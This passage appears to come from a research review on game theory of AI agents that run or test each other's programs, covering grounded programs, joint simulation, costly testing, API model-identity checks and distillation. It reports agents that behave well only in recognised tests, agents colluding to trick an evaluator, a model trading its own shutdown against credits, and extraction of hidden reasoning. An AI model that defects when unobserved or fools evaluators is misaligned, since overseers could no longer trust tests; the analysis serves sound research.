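The researchers described the other agent in several ways, including as the model's "continuation" or its "fork". These two descriptions differed only in that word, and both said that the other agent had the same context up to that point. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Predictability can't explain this difference, because the continuation and the fork were equally predictable.

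In another condition, the research team told the models that it would run the scenario many times and measure the average credits a model earned. This should favour cooperation with copies, which can expect each other to make the same choice. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative instead. Claude Fable 5.1, which was generous to almost every kind of agent in the ordinary condition, began to value credits for its copies more than credits for others.

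Perrault and Wilder caution that these results may not carry over to other settings, because current models' behaviour in such situations changes easily with the framing. This is a problem for an owner deciding whether to rely on a copy's cooperation, since even two identical models may treat each other differently if their owners describe the relationship in different words.

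## When agents can run each other's programs but not read them

The most direct way to find out what another agent will do is to run its program, whereas a similarity score is only indirect evidence. Running the program takes only black-box access, so it works even for a neural network too complicated to prove anything about. Differences in how programs are written don't matter either, since programs that behave alike give the same results.

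*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament, where programs could read each other's source code, ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The organisers of a 2014 successor added a safe way to run an opponent's program to the tournament's programming language.

### Copying the other program's answer

The obvious program of this kind has two lines:

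```
run the other program against this one
do whatever it does
```

The program cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. If one player submitted this program first, the other player's best response would be to cooperate.

Suppose a program runs its opponent's program and cooperates exactly when the opponent would cooperate. If both players submit this program, the two copies run each other forever and neither gives an answer. As Glass points out, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes when this rule meets itself. Stopping the programs after a fixed time or running them longer therefore wouldn't reveal a single correct answer.

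### A small chance of not looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra line:

```
with probability e: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program against this one and do whatever it does
```

This is a grounded program. When two of them meet, with *e* at 0.05, the first player's program reaches its decision as follows:

1. It cooperates at once with probability 5%. Otherwise, it starts a simulation of the second player's program.
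2. The simulated program also cooperates at once with probability 5%. Otherwise, it starts a simulation of the first player's program.
3. The chain continues until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running anything.
4. The program that ran it copies this action, the program above copies that, and so on up to the real program, which cooperates.

The second player's program goes through a separate chain and also cooperates. Both programs are therefore certain to cooperate, although each chain stops at a random point. The extra line also determines which of the two consistent outcomes occurs. If it made the program defect with probability *e*, two copies would always defect.

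The probability that a chain reaches *n* simulations is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations. When *e* is 0.05, the average is 19 simulations, and only about 0.6% of chains reach 100.

To see when cooperation is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits a grounded program and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability *x*. The grounded program cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise copies a simulated action, so it cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*. With the usual payoffs, the other player averages

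3(*e* + (1 − *e*)*x*) − *x* = 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*x*.

If *e* is below 2/3, this payoff rises with *x*, so the other player does best by always cooperating, which gives 2. If *e* is exactly 2/3, every *x* gives 2, and if *e* is higher, defecting is better. Two grounded programs are therefore an equilibrium if *e* is at most 2/3. The alarm formula gives the same limit because a grounded program works like an inspection that misses a defector with probability *e* and never raises a false alarm. For the two charitable funds, the limit is 1/2.

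The choice of *e* is a trade-off between running time and protection:

| *e* | Average simulations per player between two grounded programs | Defector's average payoff against a grounded program | Grounded program's average payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Unlike DupocBot, a grounded program occasionally cooperates with a defector, but it needs no proofs and is much easier to write. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that grounded programs also cooperate with several proof-based ones.

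The program resembles Tit-for-Tat, which also cooperates first and copies afterwards. Oesterheld showed how to convert other two-player repeated-game strategies in the same way, if they react only to the opponent's last move. The resulting program makes the strategy's opening move with probability *e* and otherwise reacts to the opponent's simulated action. It is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

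Most of the running time is spent passing the same answer up the chain. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise two grounded programs, work out where the chain would end and skip the simulations. But the compiler would have to read both programs, which black-box access doesn't allow.

A grounded program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake, because the other program's owner might have picked it at random from a list in which every other program cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with the program just above it. The next program down would then defect against anyone who exploits the unconditional cooperator at the top. In a tournament with many carelessly written programs, however, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit unconditional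 cooperators.

### Why a third player causes trouble

With three players, a program would naturally run both of the others. If it does so with probability 1 − *e*, it starts 2(1 − *e*) simulations on average, and each simulated program does the same. If *e* is 0.05, the average number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.9 at each level of nesting and passes 600 at the tenth.

Cooper and colleagues show that for any *e* below one half, the process may never end. Let *f* be the probability that it does. It ends if the program acts at once, or if it starts two simulations and both of them end, so

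*f* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*f*².

The solution that applies is *f* = *e*/(1 − *e*), which is only about 5% when *e* is 0.05. Raising *e* above one half would make the process end, but then, more than half the time, each program would cooperate without looking.

In some games, programs can sustain cooperation by each running one other program, chosen at random, and copying its action. Suppose each of three players either cooperates, which gives every player 1, or defects, which gives 2 to the defector alone. A player who defects while the other two cooperate gets 1 more than by cooperating. But the random copying spreads the defection to the other two players, and each of them reduces the first defector's payoff by 1 by defecting. Cooper and colleagues calculate that full cooperation is an equilibrium if *e* is at most 1/3.

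This works because defecting punishes everyone, so no player needs to know who defected first. In another of their games, one player can punish only by taking 3 from one opponent and giving it to the other. If that player's program simulates one opponent and sees a defection, it can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing someone else. If it punished the wrong player, the 3 would go to the one who should have been punished.

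### What a shared list of random numbers restores

Cooper and colleagues avoid the explosion by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below *e*. Suppose *e* is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Each of the three real programs then does the following:

1. It runs all three programs, including its own, on the list without its first two numbers. That list begins with 0.04, which is below 0.1, so the simulated programs act at once.
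2. It runs all three programs on the list without its first number, which begins with 0.35. These simulated programs first repeat step 1 and then act on what they find.
3. It looks at both sets of simulated actions and chooses its own.

This amounts to a repeated game of three rounds in which only the last round is real. A simulated program can't detect how many numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it can't determine whether its round is the real one. Because the programs have access to every earlier round, they can identify who defected first and use strategies that a grounded program can't, such as cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever.

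Many of these simulations are repeats, since different programs run the same programs on the same list. If *e* is small and the programs run every repeat, the average running time is infinite. If they store the results, they need only three new simulations per round, and the average time is finite.

With shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues recover nearly all the equilibrium outcomes that Tennenholtz found for programs that can read each other. Any achievable outcome that gives every player more than their secure payoff is an equilibrium outcome when *e* is small enough. The shared numbers also add some outcomes, because players can use them to coordinate random choices.

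The theorem has an awkward requirement that if a program makes a choice using its own random numbers, the others must punish it, because a simulation with different numbers wouldn't show what the program does. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a player who has to choose a password. Under this rule the password would come from the shared random numbers, so everyone could work it out, and only the threat of punishment would stop them from using it. The players must also agree on the source of the numbers and on *e*. If they choose different values of *e*, their programs still stop, but the match with a repeated game no longer holds.

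### Three pirates without a shared list

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program can draw its own and pass them to the programs it simulates. The simulations still end, but each player sees a different simulated history. One may see a defection where another sees everyone cooperating, so they may fail to punish together.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does.

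With a shared list, the other two pirates can agree on when to hire lawyers. A defector then gets 9 instead of 10, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. Without a shared list, the first pirate can defect three quarters of the time and use a random number that stays the same throughout each chain of simulations. Each of the others then detects the defection at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time and the first pirate averages at least 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66, because the rules pay the first two defectors in numerical order.

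Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that can run but not read each other can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates. The proof assumes that programs don't punish by refusing to stop. A program can detect a defection only if its own chain of simulations goes deeper than the defector's. If the first pirate defects only when her chain is deep, the others' chains must usually be deeper still to detect it. But the second pirate can do the same, so the first pirate's chain must also usually be deeper than his. The two conditions can't both hold.

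In the pirates' case, one punisher achieves nothing without the other. But if each player's action adds fixed amounts to everyone's payoffs, punishments add up even if they are uncoordinated. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their secure payoff, as long as the players can achieve it by randomising independently. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, so its two players don't need shared randomness, and lopsided outcomes are still possible.

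Repeated runs can also make up for some of what a single run misses. Suppose one player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to a second player, who receives double the amount. The second player can then return 4 and keep 2, which is the fair choice, or keep all 6. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's program once and sends the money only if the run produces the fair choice. A second player who is greedy 10% of the time then receives the money 90% of the time and keeps 2.4 on average when it does, for an overall average of 2.16, compared with 2 for always being fair. If the first player's program instead does two independent test runs and requires both to be fair, the average falls to 1.94, and no other probability of being greedy raises it above 2.

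The second player's program doesn't run anything here, so the extra test can't start an endless chain. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes are possible in general.

### A shared simulation that contains itself

Agents can also share a simulator. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies one that runs all the agents together in a copy of their situation and shows them all the result before they act.

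Simulation helps only if the simulated agents also have a simulation device. Otherwise, an agent that saw a simulation would know that it was itself real and that its action could no longer influence the other agent, so it would defect. The simulated device runs a further simulation, and so on. To end the chain, the device rejects each request with a small probability, say 1%. The agents at the deepest level act without seeing anything, the agents above them see the result and act, and the real agents see the whole sequence. Only the real agents' actions produce payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

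Kovarik and colleagues prove that this situation is equivalent to a repeated game in which each round is followed by another with probability *p*, the chance that the device agrees to run a simulation. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. The probability that reality is round *k* is *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*), which is also the weight of round *k* in the repeated game's average payoff. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, for any number of players.

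For example, suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate unless a simulation has shown a defection. An agent that has seen only cooperation considers defecting. With probability 1 − *p* it is real and gets 3. With probability *p* it is in a simulation, so the agents above it will see the defection and defect, and the real payoff will be 0. Defecting therefore averages 3(1 − *p*), which is no better than the 2 from cooperating if *p* is at least 1/3. Cooperation can therefore survive even if the device refuses up to two thirds of the time, the same limit as for *e* in a grounded program.

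The agent cooperates because the other agent may actually observe its action and respond. This reasoning doesn't require evidential decision theory, although the argument for cooperating with a copy often does.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations would undo the cooperation. An agent that had seen the maximum number would know that it was real and would defect. An agent one level down would then have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning would apply at each level down to the deepest. In practice, the players would need to be uncertain about where the chain of simulations might end.

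The device also permits unfair bargains. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited in every tenth round. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only when everyone gains, because each player must first agree to act through an agent that the device can simulate. But a player might agree even if it gains only slightly.

### Telling a simulation from reality

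An agent that can recognise a simulation can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. This is an undetectable deviation, as defined earlier, and it rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Imperfect recognition is less serious. Suppose a program always defects in the real game but cooperates when it recognises a simulation, which it does with probability *r*. Its average payoff against a grounded program is 3(*e* + (1 − *e*)*r*). With *e* at 0.05, it does better than it would by cooperating honestly only if *r* is above about 65%.

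Kovarik and colleagues argue that a perfect simulation is possible in principle, because an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits and a simulation can supply the same stream. They take the practical difficulty more seriously, but give an example where it doesn't arise. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does, so they give programs to a trusted third party, Cecile, who can donate up to $100,000 for each of them. The programs receive only the amounts from earlier simulations and return an amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, a program can't use those amounts to distinguish a simulation from the real run.

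If the agents had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would also have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty of fooling an agent to rise sharply the more contact it has with the outside world. A negotiating agent that reads live news and exchanges emails would be much harder to fool than a program that returns one number.

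### What running shows and what it hides

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because running a program to the end proves what it does. But one run of a program that makes random choices proves only what it did in that run. An agent that can read the code could find a line that makes the program defect once in a thousand games, while an agent that can only run it would need about a thousand runs on average to see a defection. This matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a grounded program copies rare defections about as often as they occur, and the defector loses more from them than it gains. It matters more when a single defection could do great harm.

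An agent that lets a counterpart run its program can also keep the code private, at least if the counterpart sees only inputs and outputs. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to how you should be able to show someone that you don't plan to betray them without giving them your bank password.

An agent that runs another agent's program can't be sure it is testing the right one, because an owner who hosts the program may be able to answer the tests with a different one. Cecile prevents this by running both programs herself, but Alice and Bob then have to give them to her.

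## When one side can test the other at a cost

Running another agent's program takes time and often money, and sometimes only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do.

### A trust game with a $7,000 test

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and a company offers her an AI to manage the money. If she accepts and the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and the company split equally. If the AI defects, it pretends to malfunction and the company takes all $150,000. If she declines, she keeps her $100,000 and the company gets nothing.

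To win her trust, the company shares part of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in isolation and find out whether it will cooperate. The AI either can't tell that it is in a test or can't act on the fact. If Alice tests, she then trusts a cooperating AI and walks out on a defecting one. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the results are:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
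|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice tests first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the test, the company would gain by defecting against anyone who trusted it, so Alice walks out. The test helps, but it can't guarantee cooperation. If the company always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it without testing, and the company would then do better by defecting. In an equilibrium with testing, both sides therefore randomise, and each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its options.

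Suppose the AI defects with probability *d*. Alice earns 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* on average if she trusts the AI without testing it, and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she tests it. The two are equal when 100*d* = 7, so the AI defects with probability 7/100.

Suppose Alice trusts blindly with probability *t* and tests otherwise. A cooperating AI earns the company 25 either way. A defecting AI earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she tests, for an average of 150*t*. The two payoffs are equal when *t* is 1/6, so Alice tests with probability 5/6.

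Alice averages $16,250 and the company $25,000, while both would otherwise get nothing. The AI robs her only about 1% of the time. The company gets as much as it would from guaranteed cooperation, but Alice gets $8,750 less. She spends about $5,800 of that on tests and loses the rest when the AI defects, whether or not she catches it.

The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. If the company always defects, Alice knows this without testing and walks out, and the company gains nothing by changing. This holds even if the test is free, but it would not hold if somebody paid Alice to test, because she would then always do so. However, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) points out that she would be tempted to test carelessly and keep some of the money.

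### Why cheaper tests don't mean more testing

The value of information is the difference between what Alice would earn on average if she knew the AI's choice and the most she could average without knowing it. She would average 25(1 − *d*) if she knew. Otherwise, she would choose the better of blind trust, which averages 25 − 125*d*, and walking out, which gives 0. Blind trust is better when *d* is below 1/5, and in that range the information is worth 100*d*. Its value peaks at $20,000 when *d* is 1/5, then falls to zero when the AI is certain to defect. This is why Alice doesn't test in the bad equilibrium.

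If Alice tests some of the time but not always, the value of the information must equal the cost of the test. If the information were worth more than that, she would always test, so the company would always cooperate and the information would be worthless. If it were worth less, she would never test. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this equality holds for all games of this type.

The table shows what happens at other prices.

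| Cost of test | AI defects | Alice tests | Alice's average | Company's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice tests equally often at each price because her testing has to keep the company indifferent, and the company doesn't pay for the tests. A lower price instead makes the AI more honest. Above $20,000, she never tests. In general, the tester's behaviour stays constant between a finite number of critical prices, while the other player's changes in proportion to the price.

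How often Alice tests depends only on the company's payoffs. For example, a $100,000 fine for theft would cut the company's gain from defecting to $50,000, and Alice would then test only half the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any "generalised trust game", testing adds an equilibrium that is better for both players if its cost is low enough. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the tested player could publicly commit to an action. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one of them, and a test that only one side can run doesn't help there, just as one-sided visibility didn't. In some other games, the option to test leaves one or both players worse off, and they show that there is probably no efficient way to determine in general whether it will help.

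### When a test reveals only a tendency

Alice learns exactly what the AI will do by testing it. But an AI might decide by a random draw that nobody can predict, and a test would then reveal only how often it defects. In rock-paper-scissors, testing a program helps you beat it if it always plays rock, but not if it picks each move with equal probability.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues examine a similar trust game in which one player can pay to test the other. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. She can pay $2,000 to learn the probability *p* that the robot will cooperate.

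Trusting the robot earns Alice 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive if *p* is above 5/6. She has already spent the $2,000 when she gets the result, so she will trust any robot above that level. Bob therefore has no reason to send one that always cooperates, because one that cooperates 5/6 of the time is still good enough for her and earns him about $33,300 instead of $20,000. But Alice then only breaks even on the loan and loses the price of the test, so she stops testing. Without tests, Bob's best robot always defects, and the only equilibrium outcome is that Alice walks out.

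The same problem arises in any game where the tested player sees the tester's move before acting and never picks a response when another would be better for both players. The trust game is one such game because the robot acts only after Alice has handed over the money.

One remedy is an intermediate level of trust. Suppose Alice can register her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. If the robot cooperates, each side then gains $10,000. If it defects, Alice loses $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000. Full trust is now her best choice only if

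20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) ≥ 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob's robot falls below this, Alice switches to partial trust and his average drops from about $29,400 to $11,800, so he stops at 88.2%. This leaves Alice about $5,900 from trusting such a robot, more than the test costs.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice tests 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. She averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200.

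Lending half the money wouldn't have this effect, because it would halve both her gains and her losses. She would prefer full trust to half trust exactly when she preferred it to walking out, so Bob could again go down to 5/6. Partial trust works only if it offers more gain per dollar at risk than full trust, as the safer banks do.

Tests can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose neither can earn anything unless they choose the same project, and they have different favourites. Bob usually sends a robot that chooses Alice's favourite, but sometimes sends one that chooses his own. Alice can test the robot to learn which project to choose, and this can be worth doing even if she can't be sure the robot will cooperate afterwards. With suitable payoffs, both players do better than they could without tests.

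The program game offers a further remedy. Both papers assume that after a test, Alice does whatever is best for her at that point. If she instead submits a program that she can't overrule, and that after a test trusts only robots that never defect, the 5/6 robot fails the test. In the new equilibrium, Bob sends a fully cooperative robot 98% of the time and one that always defects 2% of the time, while Alice tests 4/5 of the time. She averages $17,600 and he averages $20,000. The strict rule costs her nothing because Bob no longer sends any robot that she would regret turning away.

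Unpredictable randomness is sometimes an advantage. A test that reveals only tendencies can't give away a password that the robot will choose at random.

### What a finite test leaves open

Alice's programmer runs the AI in the same situation it will face in reality. A tester with black-box access to a commercial model can usually try only a limited number of inputs, and those tests don't constrain what the model does on any others.

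More tests help catch an AI that defects at random, but an AI that defects only when an account holds more than $1 million will pass any number of tests with smaller accounts. Its owner can add that rule without changing the results of those tests, so adding it is an undetectable deviation.

Like the simulations in program games, tests deter defection only if the AI can't tell them from the real interaction. In the first trust game, suppose that a defecting AI recognises a test with probability *r* and cooperates until the test is over. Even if Alice always tests, this AI earns the company 150*r* on average. Honest cooperation earns 25, so testing no longer deters defection if *r* is above 1/6.

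Language models can often tell evaluations from ordinary use, and Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator.

### Identifying the model behind an interface

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the company might give Alice fake code, or change the code after the test. Several research groups have worked on a narrower version of this problem, checking whether an online service runs the model it advertises. The provider's usual motive for cheating is to save money by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model.

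*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 access points, 11 failed an identity check and another three differed substantially from the official service. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) present an early statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. They gave a service 25 prompts, collected an average of ten completions for each, and did the same with a trusted copy of the advertised model. They then compared the completions position by position. If completions from the two sources match each other less often than completions from the same source do, the service is probably running something else.

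With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for subtle changes, such as storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between some closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than $1 per service.

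A provider can make detection much harder by cheating on only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that when 20% of the answers came from a less precise version of the model, the same test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. They also warn that a provider who recognises standard test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

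Later tests rely on models' habits. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner collected one-word answers like these from 165 models. With about 120 questions, the test rejected 10.6% of genuine models and accepted 10.6% of impostors. With the full set, both error rates fell to 7.3%.

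*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) applied the same idea to partial substitution. Detecting substitution on 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of requests took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries, respectively, so halving the substitution rate doubles the number of queries needed. For models that are hard to tell apart, it can quadruple the number.

Testing is harder because honest providers run the same model with different settings and default instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted Gao and colleagues' test and one other to tolerate these differences. Neither adjusted test could detect substitution on 10% of 200 requests.

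Their own method uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. Unusual settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The method corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

| Test | Requests | Share answered by another model | Detection rate | False alarms |
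|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 100% | 100%, or about 75% for some close relatives | 5% |
| Bruckner | about 120 | 100% | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 80 | 30% | 85% on average, for pairs of models that differ enough | 1.7% |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | 10% | at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases | at most 6.9% |

Mei and colleagues had the most trouble detecting an earlier version of the advertised model. In one set of tests, they detected it at most 7% of the time, even when they sent 400 requests and it answered a quarter of them.

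All four methods need a trusted copy of the advertised model, or at least access to one. Their results can also soon go out of date, so some researchers monitor services continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a 2025 project that checked 189 services hourly for more than four months. That method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words, which many services don't provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two or more first words are equally likely, so that even a small change to the model can shift its answers. This method needs only the answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

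Even correctly identifying the model doesn't reveal the owner's instructions to it. These tests also work best against a provider that cheats routinely. If a company used another model for one request in 10,000, Zhang, Zhang and Qin's figures suggest that a tester would need about 32,000 queries to notice, assuming the company picks the request at random. A company planning to cheat on one large deal could use the genuine model for everything else.

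## Whether agents' code should be withheld

A company that shows its agent's code to a counterpart may also be showing it to a competitor. The code, the prompts and the weights can all be trade secrets, and anyone who obtains the weights has the whole model.

### Copying a model from its answers

Competitors can copy much of a model without any of this. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when others distill them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24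 hours.

Three US security agencies made broader accusations in September 2026. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six Chinese companies and describes a grey market of resellers that hide where requests come from. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users. The operators got at it by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking into anything.

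Withholding code is not enough to prevent copying, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models could still be copied through their outputs even though their weights were secret. Restricting outputs seems to help more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Martindale expects direct attacks to be easier to stop than the purchase of conversations from third parties.

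These defences also hinder honest testing. The accounts Anthropic identified averaged about 670 exchanges each, only a few times as many as the 80 to 250 requests in most of the identity tests described earlier. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An agent that sends a burst of questions to check its counterpart could look like a distiller, and altered answers could make a genuine model fail the check. The tester could ask for permission first, but then the provider would know which requests were tests.

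The commercial argument is weakest for an agent's decision rule, the part that matters most for cooperation. The two charitable funds needed to publish only the few lines that decided where the money went, and could keep their methods for assessing charities secret. But sometimes the decision rule is itself the product, as with the formulas that companies such as FICO use to calculate credit scores.

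### Limits that a counterpart can read

An agent may also want to hide how much it would concede. Suppose a buyer's agent has instructions to pay up to $900 for a software licence that costs the seller nothing to supply, and the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller who can read the instructions will ask for $900, and the buyer will gain nothing. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, point out that a buyer in this position doesn't profit from revealing its true value.

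This doesn't mean the buyer should hide everything. Suppose the seller initially knows only that the licence is worth between $0 and $1,000 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The table shows what happens if the buyer can prove nothing, can prove which half of the range its value is in, or reveals the exact value.

| What the seller learns | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|
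| Nothing | $250 | $125 |
| Whether the value is above $500 | $312.50 | $156.25 |
| The exact value | $500 | $0 |

With no information, the seller's best price is $500, and half of all buyers refuse it. If the seller learns which half of the range the buyer's value is in, it still charges $500 in the upper half, where every buyer accepts. In the lower half it charges $250, and half of those buyers accept. Both sides gain because more sales go through. Repeatedly splitting the lower range in the same way would raise the seller's average revenue to about $333 and the buyer's average gain to about $167.

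This disclosure can be voluntary. No buyer gains by departing from the pattern if the seller responds to any other proof, or to silence, by assuming the buyer's value is the highest possible. Ali and colleagues prove that in a broad class of such games, voluntary disclosure can produce average payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair the players could get if someone fixed in advance what the informed side would reveal. Some of these outcomes are bad for the buyer, so the option to disclose doesn't guarantee a better deal.

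In the first example, the buyer does badly because its program's limit is the same as its owner's. Suppose instead that the program visibly refuses any price above $300 and the owner can't overrule it. The seller will ask for $300, and a buyer who values the licence at $900 will gain $600. Readable code therefore hurts an agent that would give way under pressure but helps one that has committed itself not to. However, the seller could submit a program that never accepts less than $800, and then the two programs would make no deal.

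### Who gains from a test

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer found similar differences in games where one player can pay to simulate the other. The table compares the payoffs in four of these games when there is no test and when the tester uses a free one. The tester's payoff is listed first.

| Game | No test | Free test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting an AI with savings | 0, 0 | 25, 25 |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
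| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Joint project with a password | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

In the guessing game, the tester receives 1 from the other player for a correct guess and gives the other player 1 for a wrong one. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, the option to test never hurts the tester or helps the player who might be tested, no matter how much the tester gives up to run the test. An agent in such a game should therefore reveal as little as possible.

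In the commitment game, the advantage is reversed:

| | Tested player chooses left | Tested player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Tester chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without a test, the tested player does best by choosing left whatever the tester does, so the tester chooses down and gets 2. If the tester is going to run the test, the tested player can send an agent that chooses right. The tester then does best by choosing up, which gives the tester 1 and the tested player 2. The tester is worse off even though the test is free and voluntary. The seller who reads that the buyer won't pay more than $300 is in the same position as the tester.

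In the password game, both players are worse off if one can easily simulate the other. The first player proposes a business venture that would earn each of them 100. The second would protect the profits with a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Stealing the money would raise the first player's payoff to 200, but a wrong guess would mean prison and a payoff of −999, so the first player would not risk guessing. If the first player can easily simulate the choice of password, theft becomes profitable and the second player refuses the venture. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show that a test revealing only the second player's tendencies, and not the password itself, avoids this problem.

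In another example, the best test is neither free nor prohibitively expensive. Alice can walk out or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he chooses between the joint project and a guessing game in which she almost certainly loses 150 to him. If Alice can't test, Bob would choose the guessing game, so she walks out. If the test is free, she would win the guessing game but would also steal Bob's password, so he walks out.

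Now suppose the test costs 101. Alice would still find it worth using to protect herself against the guessing game, but not to steal, which would gain her only 100. In equilibrium, she tests a quarter of the time and trusts Bob otherwise, and he chooses the guessing game once in 200 times. (The paper prints 1 in 400, but its payoffs give 1 in 200.) Alice averages about 99 and Bob 75, while both would get nothing if the test were free or unavailable. With these payoffs, any cost between 100 and 180 leaves both players better off, although Alice's gain approaches zero as the cost approaches 180.

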